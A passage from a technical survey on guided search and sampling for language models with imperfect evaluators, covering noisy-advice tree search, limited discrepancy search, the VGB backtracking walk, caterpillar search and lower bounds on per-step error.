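The algorithm that works below the threshold keeps a list of nodes it has seen but not visited and always walks to the one with the highest score. When all nodes have the same degree, it compares two listed nodes at equal depth by a vote among the pointers on the path between them. A deeper node needs a larger majority, about two extra votes for every three levels of extra depth. This handicap is necessary. *Searching a Tree with Permanently Noisy Advice* (Boczkowski, Korman and Rodeh, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, describes a searcher that ranks nodes by the total number of pointers leading towards them. If the treasure is a leaf just below the root and the other branches are deep, more pointers can lead towards nodes far down those branches than towards the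 treasure. The search can then take exponential time even when q is only a small multiple of 1/Δ.

A simpler searcher keeps no record of earlier advice. At each step, it follows the local pointer with a fixed probability and otherwise moves to a random neighbour. The earlier version proves that this takes fewer than 100 moves per level if q is below 1/(10Δ) and the probability of following the pointer is between 70 and 80 per cent. If q is above 10/Δ, the search takes exponential time for any choice of that probability. A faulty pointer sends this searcher into a wrong branch, the sound pointers there send it back, and it meets the same faulty pointer again. The algorithm with the scores uses the same evidence better because it combines all the pointers that lead out of the wrong branch as evidence against going back in.

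The table compares the 1/b threshold for accept-or-reject verdicts with the thresholds for pointers. The pointer algorithm's guarantee holds for every q strictly below the value in the third column, but the algorithm needs more computation as q approaches that value.

| Continuations per node | Verdicts: tractable up to | Pointers: proved tractable below | Pointers: exponential above |
|---|---|---|---|
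| 10 | 10% | 8.8% | 32% |
| 100 | 1% | 5.2% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 3.2% |

Pointers tolerate more error when b is large because random faults rarely agree. A faulty node can point to any of its Δ neighbours, so it seldom points towards a particular wrong leaf. Usually the fault only removes one pointer towards the correct leaf, so a wrong leaf can have as many pointers as the correct one only if about 2H nodes fail across the two paths. With accept-or-reject verdicts, H false acceptances are enough for a wrong leaf to match the correct one. On average, (ba)^H wrong leaves are accepted at every node on their paths, and no way of combining the verdicts can distinguish them from the correct leaf.

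Pointers lose this advantage when their errors are coordinated. Boczkowski and colleagues consider an adversary who chooses in advance where each node will point if it is faulty, and who makes all faulty nodes point towards the root. With probability q^H, every node on the path to the treasure is faulty, and the searcher then sees the same pointers wherever the treasure is. The threshold falls to about 1/Δ, so the searcher without memory does about as well as any other.

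These thresholds apply to the average number of moves, which a few very slow searches can dominate. Suppose the root has 1,000 leaves below it and its pointer is faulty 5 per cent of the time. In 95 per cent of cases the first attempt succeeds, but in nearly all the others the searcher has to try about 500 leaves, so the average is about 26. A searcher who accepts a small probability δ of failure can do much better than the averages suggest. Boczkowski and colleagues prove that for any fixed ε, search with q = Δ^(−ε) then takes a number of moves polynomial in H, with an exponent of the order of 1/ε. Runs of consecutive faulty nodes on the correct path slow the search, because the searcher has to explore much of the subtree around such a run before the advice becomes useful again. The longest run grows only logarithmically with H, so the subtree grows polynomially. The result describes how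 the number of moves grows, but it has little bearing on practical searches, because for ε = 1/3 the proof assumes a degree of at least 2^54.

### Fresh noise and permanent noise

If the root's pointer in the last example were redrawn at every query, a few queries would be enough to find the treasure, because the correct leaf would keep coming up while the wrong ones varied. Repeating a query averages out this kind of noise, called fresh noise, but not permanent noise, under which a wrong answer stays the same each time.

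Whether the evaluator's noise is fresh on each call or permanent for each node can decide whether search is tractable. Suppose the evaluator has a false-accept rate a of 20 per cent and a false-reject rate of 10 per cent, and the tree has a branching factor b of 10 and a single correct path of 50 steps. With one verdict per node, ba is 2 and the correct path survives with probability 0.005. If the noise is fresh, taking the majority of five verdicts lowers the error rates to 5.8 and 0.9 per cent, which reduces ba to 0.58 and raises the survival probability to 0.65. If the noise is permanent, all five verdicts on a node are the same, so the majority is no more accurate than a single verdict.

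Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, give exact costs for a program that draws candidates for each step until one passes t independent checks. Let e be the share of candidates that are wrong, a the false-accept rate and r the false-reject rate. The odds that an accepted step is wrong are

e/(1 − e) × (a/(1 − r))^t.

If half the candidates are wrong, and each check accepts a wrong candidate with probability a = 0.2 and rejects a good one with probability r = 0.1, then one check leaves 18 per cent of the accepted steps wrong. Requiring each candidate to pass three independent checks reduces this to 1.1 per cent. The extra checks also reject more good candidates, so the average number of candidates per step rises from 1.8 to 2.7 and the number of checks from 1.8 to 8.1. To keep the risk of any error in an H-step output constant, the number of checks per candidate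 need only grow as log H, and at these error rates the total number of candidates the program draws grows as about H^1.07.

Zhao and colleagues also treat the case in which some wrong candidates are more convincing than others. If each wrong candidate has its own probability V of passing a check, the false-accept rate after t checks is the average of V^t instead of a^t. Suppose one wrong candidate in five always passes and the rest never do. The false-accept rate then stays at 20 per cent however many times the check is repeated. In an intermediate case, one in ten always passes and the others pass one time in nine. The rate again starts at 20 per cent, but repetition can only bring it down towards 10 per cent. That limit equals the branching-process threshold when b = 10.

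A learned evaluator mostly resembles permanent advice. A trained network that outputs a score gives the same text the same score every time, apart from small numerical effects. A language model that writes out its judgement adds some fresh noise because it samples its words, but it also has fixed tendencies. In Iyengar's experiment, a majority vote over nine judge calls accepted about as many wrong answers on MATH-500 as a single call did.

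When the base model completes a prefix many times and an exact checker scores the results, each new estimate of the prefix's value has an independent random error. Low values take many completions to estimate. If one completion in a hundred succeeds, it takes about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a success. A network trained on such estimates scores prefixes with less computation, but it repeats its remaining errors whenever it scores the same prefix. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) reports unstable scores from a value network built on the 8-billion-parameter model LLaMA-3-8B, especially on hard problems, and attributes them to the high variance of the estimates used in training.

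Evidence from nearby nodes can partly replace repeated queries. In *The Query Complexity of Searching Trees with Permanently Noisy Advice* (Boczkowski, Feige and colleagues, 2025), the searcher can inspect any node of a known tree of n nodes without walking to it. When q is below the 1/√Δ threshold, the expected number of inspections is at most on the order of √Δ × log Δ × (log n)². The earlier version explains that in such algorithms the searcher picks a node that splits the tree into small parts, then explores its surroundings instead of querying that node again to find out which part contains the treasure. The counterpart for text would be to score several continuations or paraphrases of a prefix, which helps only if the evaluator doesn't make the same mistake on all of them.

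### Limited discrepancy search

A search that prunes permanently never returns to a branch that the evaluator wrongly rejected. The alternative is to postpone branches that the evaluator ranks low. Harvey and Ginsberg (1995) designed such a method, limited discrepancy search, for heuristics that make only a few mistakes on the way to a solution.

Their tree is binary, and at each node the heuristic prefers one of the two continuations. A discrepancy is a step that goes against this preference. The search first tries the path with no discrepancies, then all paths with at most one, then all paths with at most two, and so on. Korf (1996), in *Improved Limited Discrepancy Search*, gives the number of leaves with exactly k discrepancies as the binomial coefficient

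H! / (k! × (H − k)!).

The table shows the counts for H = 50. The last column gives the probability of having found the solution, assuming that there is only one and that, at each step leading to it, the heuristic has an independent 5 per cent chance of ranking the wrong continuation higher.

| Discrepancies k | Leaves with exactly k | Leaves with at most k | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
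| 0 | 1 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 | 50 | 51 | 28% |
| 2 | 1,225 | 1,276 | 54% |
| 3 | 19,600 | 20,876 | 76% |
| 4 | 230,300 | 251,176 | 90% |

If the heuristic makes a fixed number of errors, k, on the way to the correct leaf, the number of leaves to search grows polynomially with the depth of the tree, H, roughly as H^k. If it errs at a constant rate, the number of errors grows with H and the search becomes exponential again. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the path to the correct leaf has about five discrepancies (branches that go against the heuristic) when H = 100 and about ten when H = 200. The shallower tree has 75 million leaves with exactly five discrepancies, and the deeper one has 2 × 10^16 with exactly ten.

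The method does better when there are many solutions. Harvey and Ginsberg calculated the chances of success for a tree of height 30 in which about one leaf in a thousand is a solution. Random sampling needs 1,300 attempts for an 80 per cent chance of success. Limited discrepancy search needs 11 if the heuristic's first choice at any node with a solution below it has a 0.95 probability of also leading to a solution. Ordinary depth-first search with the same heuristic hardly improves on the 21 per cent chance of its first attempt, because it takes a long time to leave a wrong branch.

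When a node has more than two continuations, a discrepancy can be defined in more than one way. If every continuation except the top-ranked one counts, each discrepancy has b − 1 alternatives, and for b = 10 the number of leaves with three discrepancies rises from 19,600 to 14 million. To keep the search small, Harvey and Ginsberg would allow only the next-best continuation.

Limited discrepancy search also needs a fairly good heuristic. Korf tested an improved version on dividing a list of numbers into two groups with nearly equal sums. It found perfect divisions sooner than depth-first search when the heuristic was strong, but later when it was weaker. Korf suggests that the method spreads its attempts too widely, trying each subproblem once before moving to another. Limited discrepancy search also makes no use of what it finds in a subproblem, whereas the algorithm for noisy advice uses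 the pointers inside a wrong branch as evidence for leaving it.

### Where independence fails

All these calculations assume that errors at different nodes are independent. This is doubtful for language models, because a prefix and its continuation share nearly all their text. In the earlier example, with b = 10 and a false-accept rate of 5 per cent, independent errors lead the search to examine an average of 2 nodes in each wrong branch. If the evaluator instead rejects 95 per cent of wrong branches at the first node and accepts every node in the rest, its false-accept rate is still 5 per cent, but a wrong branch that it accepts has 10^50 nodes fifty levels down. The number of nodes searched therefore depends on the probability that the evaluator accepts a wrong continuation when it has already accepted the wrong parent.

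Researchers in classical search had the same problem. Korf, Reid and Edelkamp's formula predicted the work of IDA\*, a version of A\* that uses little memory, from the overall distribution of heuristic values. Zahavi, Felner and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting the Performance of IDA\* using Conditional Distributions*, found that this formula could be very inaccurate at practical depths. They predicted the work better for sliding-tile puzzles and Rubik's Cube by making the distribution of heuristic values at each node depend on local properties of the search.

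Clustered errors can also help. If the evaluator's false rejections all fall on one problem in ten, its average false-reject rate may be 10 per cent, but the correct path always survives on the other nine problems. Under the formula for independent errors, the correct path would survive on only one problem in 200. However, more attempts with the same evaluator are useless on the tenth problem.

A second correct continuation helps much less if it expresses the same idea as the first. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* found many such duplicates in search trees for school mathematics, for example "3+4=7" and "4+3=7". If the evaluator accepts or rejects both together, the survival probability for 50 steps at a 10 per cent false-reject rate falls from 0.988 back to 0.005.

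An evaluator's verdict can also depend on text that should be irrelevant. Phua and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on records of a program solving logic puzzles. They then compared 28,420 pairs of cases with the same puzzle state but different earlier steps. A standard transformer chose the same next action in only 71 per cent of the pairs, while a version without access to the earlier steps did so in all of them. Phua and colleagues suggest that clearing earlier steps from a language model's context might have a similar effect without retraining.

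An average error rate can predict the results of single runs well but be misleading for repeated attempts. Zhao and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carry out chains of 16 arithmetic steps. It made errors on an average of 4.9 per cent of steps, which implied that 45 per cent of the chains would be correct, and 51 of 100 were. But when they sampled repeatedly from the same point in a chain, the share of wrong answers varied sharply from one point to another, so a single error rate did not describe the data. These were errors by the base model, but similar variation in an evaluator's error rate would limit how much repeated checks could help.

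Finally, error rates change with depth. Walsh (1997) observes in *Depth-Bounded Discrepancy Search* that heuristics are more likely to be wrong near the top of the tree than near the bottom, as Harvey and Ginsberg had also found. This pattern is fairly harmless for false acceptances. Suppose b = 10 and the false-accept rate is 30 per cent in the first five levels and 5 per cent below them. A wrong branch that starts at the root triples in width at each early level and then halves at each later one, for a total of about 200 nodes at any output length. The pattern is worse for false rejections, because a single correct path must pass through every early level. At a false-reject rate of 30 per cent, it survives the first five levels with probability 0.17.

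## Sampling with an approximate value function: why backtracking matters

A process evaluator for a language model usually estimates a chance of success, so it is natural to measure its error as a factor. An estimate of 2 per cent for a partial output whose true value is 1 per cent is off by a factor of two. In October 2025, Rohatgi and colleagues worked out how large this factor can be before guided sampling fails. On long outputs, a sampler that only moves forward can drift far from its target even when every score is within 10 per cent of the truth. If the sampler sometimes erases its last step, it can reach the target with scores that are off by a factor of two, and the number of steps it needs grows polynomially with the length of the output.

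### The target distribution

The task is to draw a random good output, not to find the best one. Each finished output y should appear with probability

target(y) = base(y) × w(y) / V(root),

where base(y) is the base model's probability of writing y, w(y) is a weight that is never negative, and V(root) is the average weight of the base model's outputs. If w is 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones, the target is the distribution one gets by sampling from the base model and discarding every wrong output. For a graded reward r, the weight can be exp(r/β), where a smaller β favours high rewards more strongly. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the base model aims at the same distribution. Sampling from it preserves the variety of the base model's good outputs, which is useful when, for example, a programmer wants many different test cases for one function.

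The value V of a partial output is now its expected weight if the base model writes the rest. With exact values, step-by-step sampling solves the task by picking each continuation with probability equal to the base model's probability times V(new prefix) / V(old prefix). Multiplying these probabilities over a whole output cancels the value of every intermediate prefix and leaves base(y) × w(y) / V(root).

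The amount of sampling needed depends on coverage. Step-level coverage is the largest ratio of the target's probability to the base model's at any single step, and sequence-level coverage is the largest such ratio for a whole output. In the tree for solving 2(x + 3) = 14, the correct steps have ratios of 2, 1.25 and 1.11, so the step-level coverage is 2 and the sequence-level coverage is 2.78. With exact values, step-by-step sampling needs on the order of H draws multiplied by the step-level coverage. When drawing whole outputs, the number of attempts needed is proportional to the sequence-level coverage, which was 2^50 in the 50-step example. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method that scores only finished outputs can do better in the worst case.

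### Small errors that accumulate

In the first counterexample, the base model writes a, b or c with equal probability at every step, and an output is good if it contains no c. A prefix of h letters without a c therefore has value (2/3)^(H−h), and a prefix with a c has value 0. The target distribution is uniform over strings of a and b.

Now suppose that the evaluator multiplies the value of every prefix ending in a by 1 + e and makes no other mistake. The step-by-step sampler then writes a with probability (1 + e)/(2 + e), which is 52.4 per cent for e = 0.1. Over H steps, the expected number of a's exceeds the correct number by about eH/4, while the natural variation in that number is only about √H/2. The bias therefore stands out once e√H is large. The table shows how much of the sampler's probability one would have to move to other outputs to match the target:

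| Error factor 1 + e | H = 100 | H = 1,000 | H = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 2% | 6% | 20% |
| 1.1 | 19% | 55% | 98% |
| 2 | 91% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

No pattern of errors can do much worse than this one. Adding up the divergence at each step shows that the misplaced share is at most √H × ln(1 + e). For a 10 per cent error, this bound reaches 1 at about H = 110 and so no longer limits the share, although the misplaced share in the example is still moderate at that length.

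All the outputs in this example are still good, because the evaluator detects every c, but their distribution is wrong. With an error factor of 2 and H = 100, a string with equal numbers of a and b is 360 times less likely than it should be. At H = 1,000 the factor is about 4 × 10^25, so someone who needs a good output with a further property that only balanced strings have, and that the evaluator does not score, would practically never get one.

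The errors accumulate because the evaluator's scores are inconsistent from one step to the next. With e = 0.1, it scores a prefix ending in a at 1.1 times the true value, but the average score of that prefix's continuations is only 1.05 times what it should be. The inflated score makes the sampler too likely to write a, and because the inflation does not fully carry over to the next step, the same error can be added again there. This mismatch between a prefix's score and the average score of its continuations is called the Bellman error. If it is zero everywhere, the scores are the exact values for some other set of weights. Step-by-step sampling then produces the distribution with those weights, and its distance from the intended target depends on e but not on H.

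One can avoid Bellman error by training a second language model and scoring each prefix by its probability under that model divided by its probability under the base model. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that the lack of Bellman error explains why these implicit value functions seem to guide individual steps better than networks that predict the value directly. However, implicit value functions may be harder to learn.

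### Scores that arrive one step late

In the second counterexample, the base model generates strings of H random binary digits. Each 1 multiplies a string's weight by 2.72, so under the target distribution each digit is 1 with probability 0.73. The evaluator gives each prefix the exact value of the prefix one digit shorter, and its scores are never off by more than a factor of two.

These scores don't help step-by-step sampling. Each score depends only on the digits before the one being chosen, so both options for the next digit get the same score and the sampler picks between them at random, just as the base model does. For H = 100, a typical string from the target has 73 ones, but only about one random string in 400,000 has at least that many. Because of the errors in the scores, the desired outputs here do become exponentially harder to find as H grows.

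The scores nevertheless contain all the information the sampler needs. As soon as it has written a digit, the scores of the next continuations show whether that digit was a good choice. A sampler that could go back could use that information.

### Beam search with exact values

Some search procedures can fail even with an exact value function. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with random binary strings of even length H. Strings that start with 1 all have the tiny reward 2^(1−H/2). A string that starts with 0 has a reward of 1 if its second half is all zeros, and 0 otherwise. Until the halfway point, every prefix starting with 0 has the value 2^(−H/2), the chance that the base model will write the required zeros. Every prefix starting with 1 has twice that value.

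Beam search therefore discards every prefix that starts with 0 unless its beam is wider than 2^(H/2−1), which is 5.6 × 10^14 for H = 100. After discarding them, it returns an output with a reward of about 2 × 10^−15. The step-by-step sampler uses the same scores but starts with 0 in one run out of three. From then on, it follows the exact values to a reward of 1.

Beam search fails here because the value function measures the average reward the base model would get without guidance, but a guided search can easily write the zeros. This failure can occur only with graded rewards. If all rewards were 0 or 1, any prefix with a positive value would have a correct completion, and a beam search that examined every continuation would find one. Beam search would also succeed, even with width 1, if it scored each prefix by the best reward reachable from it instead of the average, but averaging over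 the base model's completions can't estimate that best reward. Beam search does better than sampling on some other problems.

### Random backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy, which they call VGB, is a random walk on the prefix tree that can move up as well as down. At a given prefix, it assigns these weights to its possible moves:

- erasing the last step has a weight equal to the score of the current prefix;
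- adding a step has a weight equal to the base model's probability for that step times the score of the resulting prefix.

The walk then picks a move with probability proportional to its weight. At the root it can only add a step, and at a leaf it can only erase one. Before each move, the walk pauses with probability one half so that it doesn't alternate forever between odd and even depths. After a fixed number of moves, the procedure returns the current node if it is a leaf and otherwise starts again.

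When the scores are exact, the weights of all the forward moves add up to the score of the current prefix, so the walk is equally likely to go forward or back. Errors in the scores shift this balance in a useful way. In the three-letter example with e = 0.1, the walk adds a too often, but it also goes back more often from a prefix ending in a (51.2 per cent of the time) than from one ending in b (48.8 per cent). With the scores that arrive one step late, the walk picks each new digit with no information about it, then erases a 0 with probability 0.65 and a 1 with probability 0.41.

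With an exact checker scoring finished outputs, the corrections make VGB visit the leaves in exactly the right proportions in the long run. Each edge between a prefix and its parent has a weight equal to the base model's probability of writing the prefix times the prefix's score. At every node, VGB chooses among the adjoining edges in proportion to these weights, so its long-run time at each node is proportional to the total weight of the edges that meet there. A leaf has only one edge, and the exact checker makes the weight of that edge base(y) × w(y), which is the leaf's correct share. Errors at the inner nodes change how long the walk spends at those nodes and how soon it settles into its long-run pattern, but not the proportions among the leaves.

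Backtracking can't correct mistakes made by the evaluator of finished outputs. If that evaluator accepts or rejects each output, the walk converges to the distribution of accepted outputs, including any accepted by mistake. Its success rate therefore has the same ceiling as drawing whole outputs and filtering them with that evaluator.

VGB generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. They wanted to draw random solutions to problems such as satisfying a logical formula, using a program that estimates how many solutions remain once some variables are fixed. An earlier method, which Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani published in 1986, fixed the variables one after another, so errors in the estimates accumulated. Sinclair and Jerrum let the walk unfix variables as well. Their walk can sample to any desired accuracy even if the estimates are off by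 a factor that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. In the terms used here, their base model chooses uniformly, the weights are 0 or 1, and the estimated count is the value function.

### How long the walk takes

Suppose an exact checker scores the leaves and every other score is within a factor of 1 + e of the true value. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the walk then needs a number of moves of the order of

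H² × (1 + e)⁴,

apart from logarithmic factors, to come as close to the target as one wants. At that point it is at a leaf with probability at least 1 / (8(1 + e)H). For H = 100, the formula gives about 15,000 moves for an error factor of 1.1, 160,000 for a factor of 2 and 100 million for a factor of 10, before constants. Each move requires scoring all possible continuations or, if there are too many, a number of draws that depends on the step-level coverage.

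The proof depends on how easily the walk can leave any part of the tree. A single edge connects the subtree below a given prefix to the rest of the tree. With exact values, the edges at each level of the subtree have the same total weight as this connecting edge, because the value of a prefix is the average value of its continuations. There are at most H levels, so the connecting edge has at least about 1/H of the subtree's weight, and the walk can't stay trapped for long. In the worst case, errors shrink the connecting edge by a factor of 1 + e and enlarge the edges below it by the same factor, which reduces its share to about 1/((1 + e)²H). By a standard theorem, the settling time is at most proportional to the inverse square of this share, which gives the H² and the fourth power of 1 + e in the bound.

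Because the walk may have to start again about H times before it stops at a leaf, the total number of moves is on the order of H³. Making the walk pause longer at leaves reduces this to H². Rohatgi and colleagues suspect that algorithms of this kind cannot do better than H². If the scores happen to be exact, this is much slower than step-by-step sampling, which would finish in H steps. In their experiments, they stop the walk at the first leaf it reaches, which saves time but can bias the outputs.

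The tolerance for error has the same form as in the theorems on A\*. Treating the negative logarithm of the value as a distance to the goal turns a constant error factor into a constant absolute error, which Pohl showed to be harmless on trees. An error factor that grows as a power of H becomes a logarithmic error, the largest that keeps A\* polynomial in the worst case, and VGB's running time also stays polynomial. The theorem has the same weakness as those on A\*. The true value of a dead end is zero, and a score within a constant factor of zero must also be zero, so the evaluator has to recognise every dead end.

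Particle methods can also keep errors from accumulating, even though they never backtrack. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove guarantees for these methods comparable to those for backtracking, under the same assumptions. They also show that a run of VGB corresponds, move for move, to a run of a certain particle method. A single particle that never backtracks avoids accumulating errors only when the values are exact.

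Other researchers have adapted VGB to different kinds of generator. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) applies it to models that start from fully masked text and gradually reveal the tokens. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) applies it to continuous data and tests it on a known two-dimensional target distribution, varying only the error of the process evaluator. When the error was high, the distance between the samples and the target fell from 2.78 after 512 returns to a finished sample to 1.07 after 32,768, compared with 1.00 for an exact evaluator. As in the theorem for text, errors in the intermediate scores slowed convergence but did not change the distribution to which the samples converged.

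### Accuracy on average

A trained network is unlikely to be within a fixed factor of the true value on every prefix. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for scores that are accurate on average. If V̂ is the score and V is the true value, the averages of V̂/V and V/V̂ must each be at most 1 + e at every depth, taken over prefixes of outputs drawn from the target distribution. This theorem no longer requires an exact checker.

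The guarantee is weaker because, after on the order of H⁵ × (1 + e)⁶ / δ⁴ moves, the walk may still give some outputs far too little probability. But outside a set of outputs with at most δ of the target probability, each output has at least δ / (48H(1 + e)²) times its correct probability. One can then run the walk many times and use an exact checker to pick a good output. For H = 100, an error factor of 2 and δ = 0.1, the formulas give 6 × 10^15 moves and a minimum of 1/192,000 of the correct probability. Rohatgi and colleagues did not try to find the lowest possible powers of H, so these formulas show only that the number of moves is polynomial.

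Bounding the average of V/V̂ limits how much the evaluator can underrate prefixes of good outputs, and bounding the average of V̂/V limits overrating. If all values are positive, the second condition is equivalent to requiring that, at each depth, the average score of the base model's own prefixes be at most 1 + e times the base model's overall success rate. This is very strict on hard problems. Suppose the base model succeeds once in a billion attempts, and the evaluator gives a score of 0.5 to a nearly hopeless first step that the base model writes half the time. The edge to that step has a weight of 0.25, while the edges to all the good first steps have a combined weight of about 10^−9. In the long run, the walk crosses the bad edge about 250 million times for every time it crosses a good one.

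### Accuracy measures that are not enough

Developers usually train a value network on rollouts, which are completions that the base model writes from a given prefix, until the squared difference between the network's scores and the rollouts' results is small. This can achieve little on a hard problem, as in the three-letter example. At H = 50, the value of the root is (2/3)^50, or 1.6 × 10^−9, so a million rollouts from the root have a 0.16 per cent chance of including even one success. Detecting that *a* is a better first letter than *c* would take more than a billion rollouts.

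A network that outputs zero near the root is wrong by less than two billionths. Its expected squared error at the root exceeds that of a perfect network by the square of the value, about 2.5 × 10^−18, a difference no training procedure could detect. But its multiplicative error is infinite, and it gives the search no guidance. The difficulty disappears near the end of the output. After 40 letters without a c, the value is (2/3)^10, or 1.7 per cent, which a few hundred rollouts can estimate roughly.

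Rohatgi and colleagues turn this into a general result about additive error, the difference between score and value. Suppose exactly one string of H binary digits is good, and the evaluator gives zero to every prefix in the first half and exact values after that. For H = 100, its additive error is at most 2^−50, about 10^−15. Yet every score is zero until the search has guessed the first 50 digits correctly.

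An additive error is harmless only if it is small compared with V(root), the rate at which the base model succeeds on the problem. If the error is at most e × V(root) everywhere, adding e × V(root) to every score prevents underrating and raises the average score only slightly, so the adjusted scores meet the average-case conditions with 2e in place of e. But this requires knowing the success rate roughly, and the scores must be precise to a fraction of that rate.

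An evaluator can also fail when its error factor is close to 1 on average over the base model's outputs, which is the average that training on rollouts would naturally control. In another of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, almost all the reward is on outputs that begin with H/2 zeros, a prefix the base model writes with probability 2^(−H/2). The evaluator is accurate up to the end of that prefix, but then gives all continuations the same score, even though half of the target's probability is on a single hidden string. The average error is only about 2^(−H/2) because the base model rarely writes the prefix. A search that does better in the first half is more likely to reach the part where the evaluator can't guide it.

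An evaluator's estimate of the logarithm of the value can have a small mean squared error over both the base model's outputs and the target's, and its scores can still be useless. In the proof's example, half of the target's outputs start with 0 and then almost always follow a hidden string. The evaluator scores every prefix that starts with 0 as if it followed the string, so it is wrong on those that depart from it. The base model almost never produces these prefixes because it rarely starts with 0, and the target almost never does because it rarely departs from the string. For H = 100, the probability is at most 10^−8 under the base model and 10^−6 under the target, so the errors hardly affect either average. But the search needs correct scores for these prefixes in order to reject them. Without an exact checker, it has to guess the other 99 digits.

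The average-case conditions exclude this evaluator because they use the ratio V̂/V instead of its logarithm. The evaluator overrates departures so much that this ratio averages about 2^98 under the target, even though departures are rare. Rohatgi and colleagues expect the search would remain exponential with an exact checker, but have not proved it.

Given these results, a low test error is weak evidence that a value network can guide a long search. Rollouts estimate values well on problems that the base model already solves fairly often, but blind sampling with an exact checker is also practical on those problems. A value network can extend search to harder problems only if what it learns from easier problems, or from late steps, carries over to the early steps of the harder ones. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open when ordinary training produces scores that meet their conditions.

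### Searching for a target instead of sampling

The search needs less backtracking if any correct output will do. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) studies a search that can return to any partial output it has seen and draw one new continuation from there. The search stops when it reaches a target, and the paper measures the search's efficiency by the number of draws. The model comes from *Markov Chains with Rewinding* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and colleagues, 2026), a more general study of random processes that can be rewound. That paper traces the idea to older techniques, such as restarting a randomised algorithm that takes too long.

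The central quantity is the expected number of draws that the best possible search needs from a given state. Given the exact value of this number for each state, the optimal method keeps one current state, draws continuations from it until one has a lower expected number of draws, moves there, and never returns to an earlier state. The states it visits form a path with discarded attempts hanging from it, a shape that graph theorists call a caterpillar.

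This is because a new draw can't make an old state more attractive. If the best plan after drawing a new state were to continue from an older one, that plan was already available before the draw, so the search could have started with it. When half of the continuations at every step are fatal, the caterpillar search needs two draws per step on average, the same as step-by-step sampling with exact values.

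Unlike the value function, the expected number of draws still needed takes guidance at later steps into account. In the beam search example with H = 100, a prefix of one 0 has a value of 2^−50, but a guided search can complete it in about 149 draws, 49 for the free digits and two for each of the 50 required zeros. No completion of a prefix that starts with 1 earns a reward of 1, so ranking prefixes by the expected number of draws still needed would pick the right branch.

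In practice, a search has only an estimate of how many more draws it needs. If the evaluator's noise is independent on each call, the search can average several calls. Azarmehr and colleagues prove that with a typical relative error of e, the search needs at most on the order of e² × C³ × log C draws, where C is the optimal number. If an adversary can choose the errors, up to a relative size of e, any search can need exponentially many draws. In their construction, the target is a leaf of a tree in which each inner node has Δ neighbours. For a path of 1,000 steps and a 10 per cent error, the scores give no information about the right direction for the first 10 steps, so the search has to explore a constant fraction of about Δ^10 nodes, while the optimal number of draws is 1,000Δ.

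This result is consistent with the guarantee for VGB, which holds for any placement of errors within a constant factor. The factor applies to the remaining cost in this result and to the value in VGB's guarantee. An error of 10 per cent in a remaining cost of 1,000 steps is 100 steps. If each step halves the chance of success, that is a factor of 2^100 in the value. A constant factor in the value corresponds to an error of only a few steps.

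Azarmehr and colleagues tested a version that can return to any earlier state, because the strict version could not recover after moving to an overrated state. It chooses states with low estimated costs more often. They used GPT-4 as both base model and evaluator on 100 hard instances of the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. The new method solved 81 per cent, using 15,300 tokens per game on average. Tree of Thoughts, a beam search that keeps the five best states, solved 74 per cent with 19,200 tokens. The new method had two runs at each instance but still used fewer tokens in total. On 20 small crosswords, it solved three and a shortened version of Tree of Thoughts solved one. Since the tested version is not the one in the optimality theorem, the results support flexible backtracking in general more than the caterpillar shape itself.

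## Error per step, particle methods and lower bounds

The guarantee for VGB, the backtracking random walk, limits how far each score may be from the true value of its prefix, which takes many rollouts to estimate. The Bellman error, the mismatch between a prefix's score and the average score of its next steps, is easier to measure because it requires no finished outputs. In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) conclude that this error must shrink roughly as 1/H for guided sampling to be tractable. VGB tolerates a constant error factor at any length, but the two requirements can't be compared directly because they apply to different errors.

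### Two limits on the scores

Zhu and Lu treat the scores of finished outputs as correct, because these define the target distribution, and put two conditions on the evaluator. The first limits the Bellman error. At every prefix, the score must be within a factor of 1 + e of the average score of its continuations, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Suppose a prefix scores 0.30 and its two equally likely continuations score 0.50 and 0.16. Their average is 0.33, so the error factor is 1.1 and e is 0.1.

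The second condition, the ratio bound, is that a single step can multiply or divide the score by at most L. L can be large even when e is small, because a good step and a bad one can have very different scores as long as their average is right. The ratio bound rules out scores of zero, so a wrong answer must keep a small positive weight, and the theory doesn't cover steps that make a correct answer impossible.

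### A good region that looks like all the others

Under these conditions, any sampler that misplaces at most a third of the target's probability needs, in the worst case, a number of steps of the order of

(1 + e)^(2H/3).

The bound applies to every method that learns about the problem only by drawing steps from the base model and querying the evaluator.

The proof uses an example in which one good region is hidden among many. The strings are binary and the error is e = 1, so scores may be off by a factor of two per step. Every prefix scores 1 through the first two-thirds of the output. One of the 2^(2H/3) prefixes of that length, chosen at random, is special. Below it the score doubles at every step, and below all the others it halves. The outputs below the special prefix end with scores 2^(2H/3) times as high as the rest, which makes up for their rarity and gives them slightly more than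 half of the target's probability. A sampler that misplaces at most a third of the probability must produce one of these outputs more than one time in six. The scores don't distinguish the special prefix before the two-thirds point, so the sampler can only try one prefix after another, and it needs at least 2^(2H/3)/6 attempts.

For other error sizes, the paper sets the number of continuations per step to 1 + e, which is impossible when e is not a whole number. Letting the text branch in two only at every k-th step, where (1 + e)^k is about 2, can fix this and still leaves about (1 + e)^(2H/3) regions to search.

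For H = 100, the expression is about 2 at e = 0.01, 575 at e = 0.1 and 5 × 10^11 at e = 0.5. Judged by the lower bound alone, an error of 1 per cent per step is harmless at this length. For H = 1,000, the expression is 760 at e = 0.01 and 4 × 10^27 at e = 0.1.

### Errors that compound and errors that cancel

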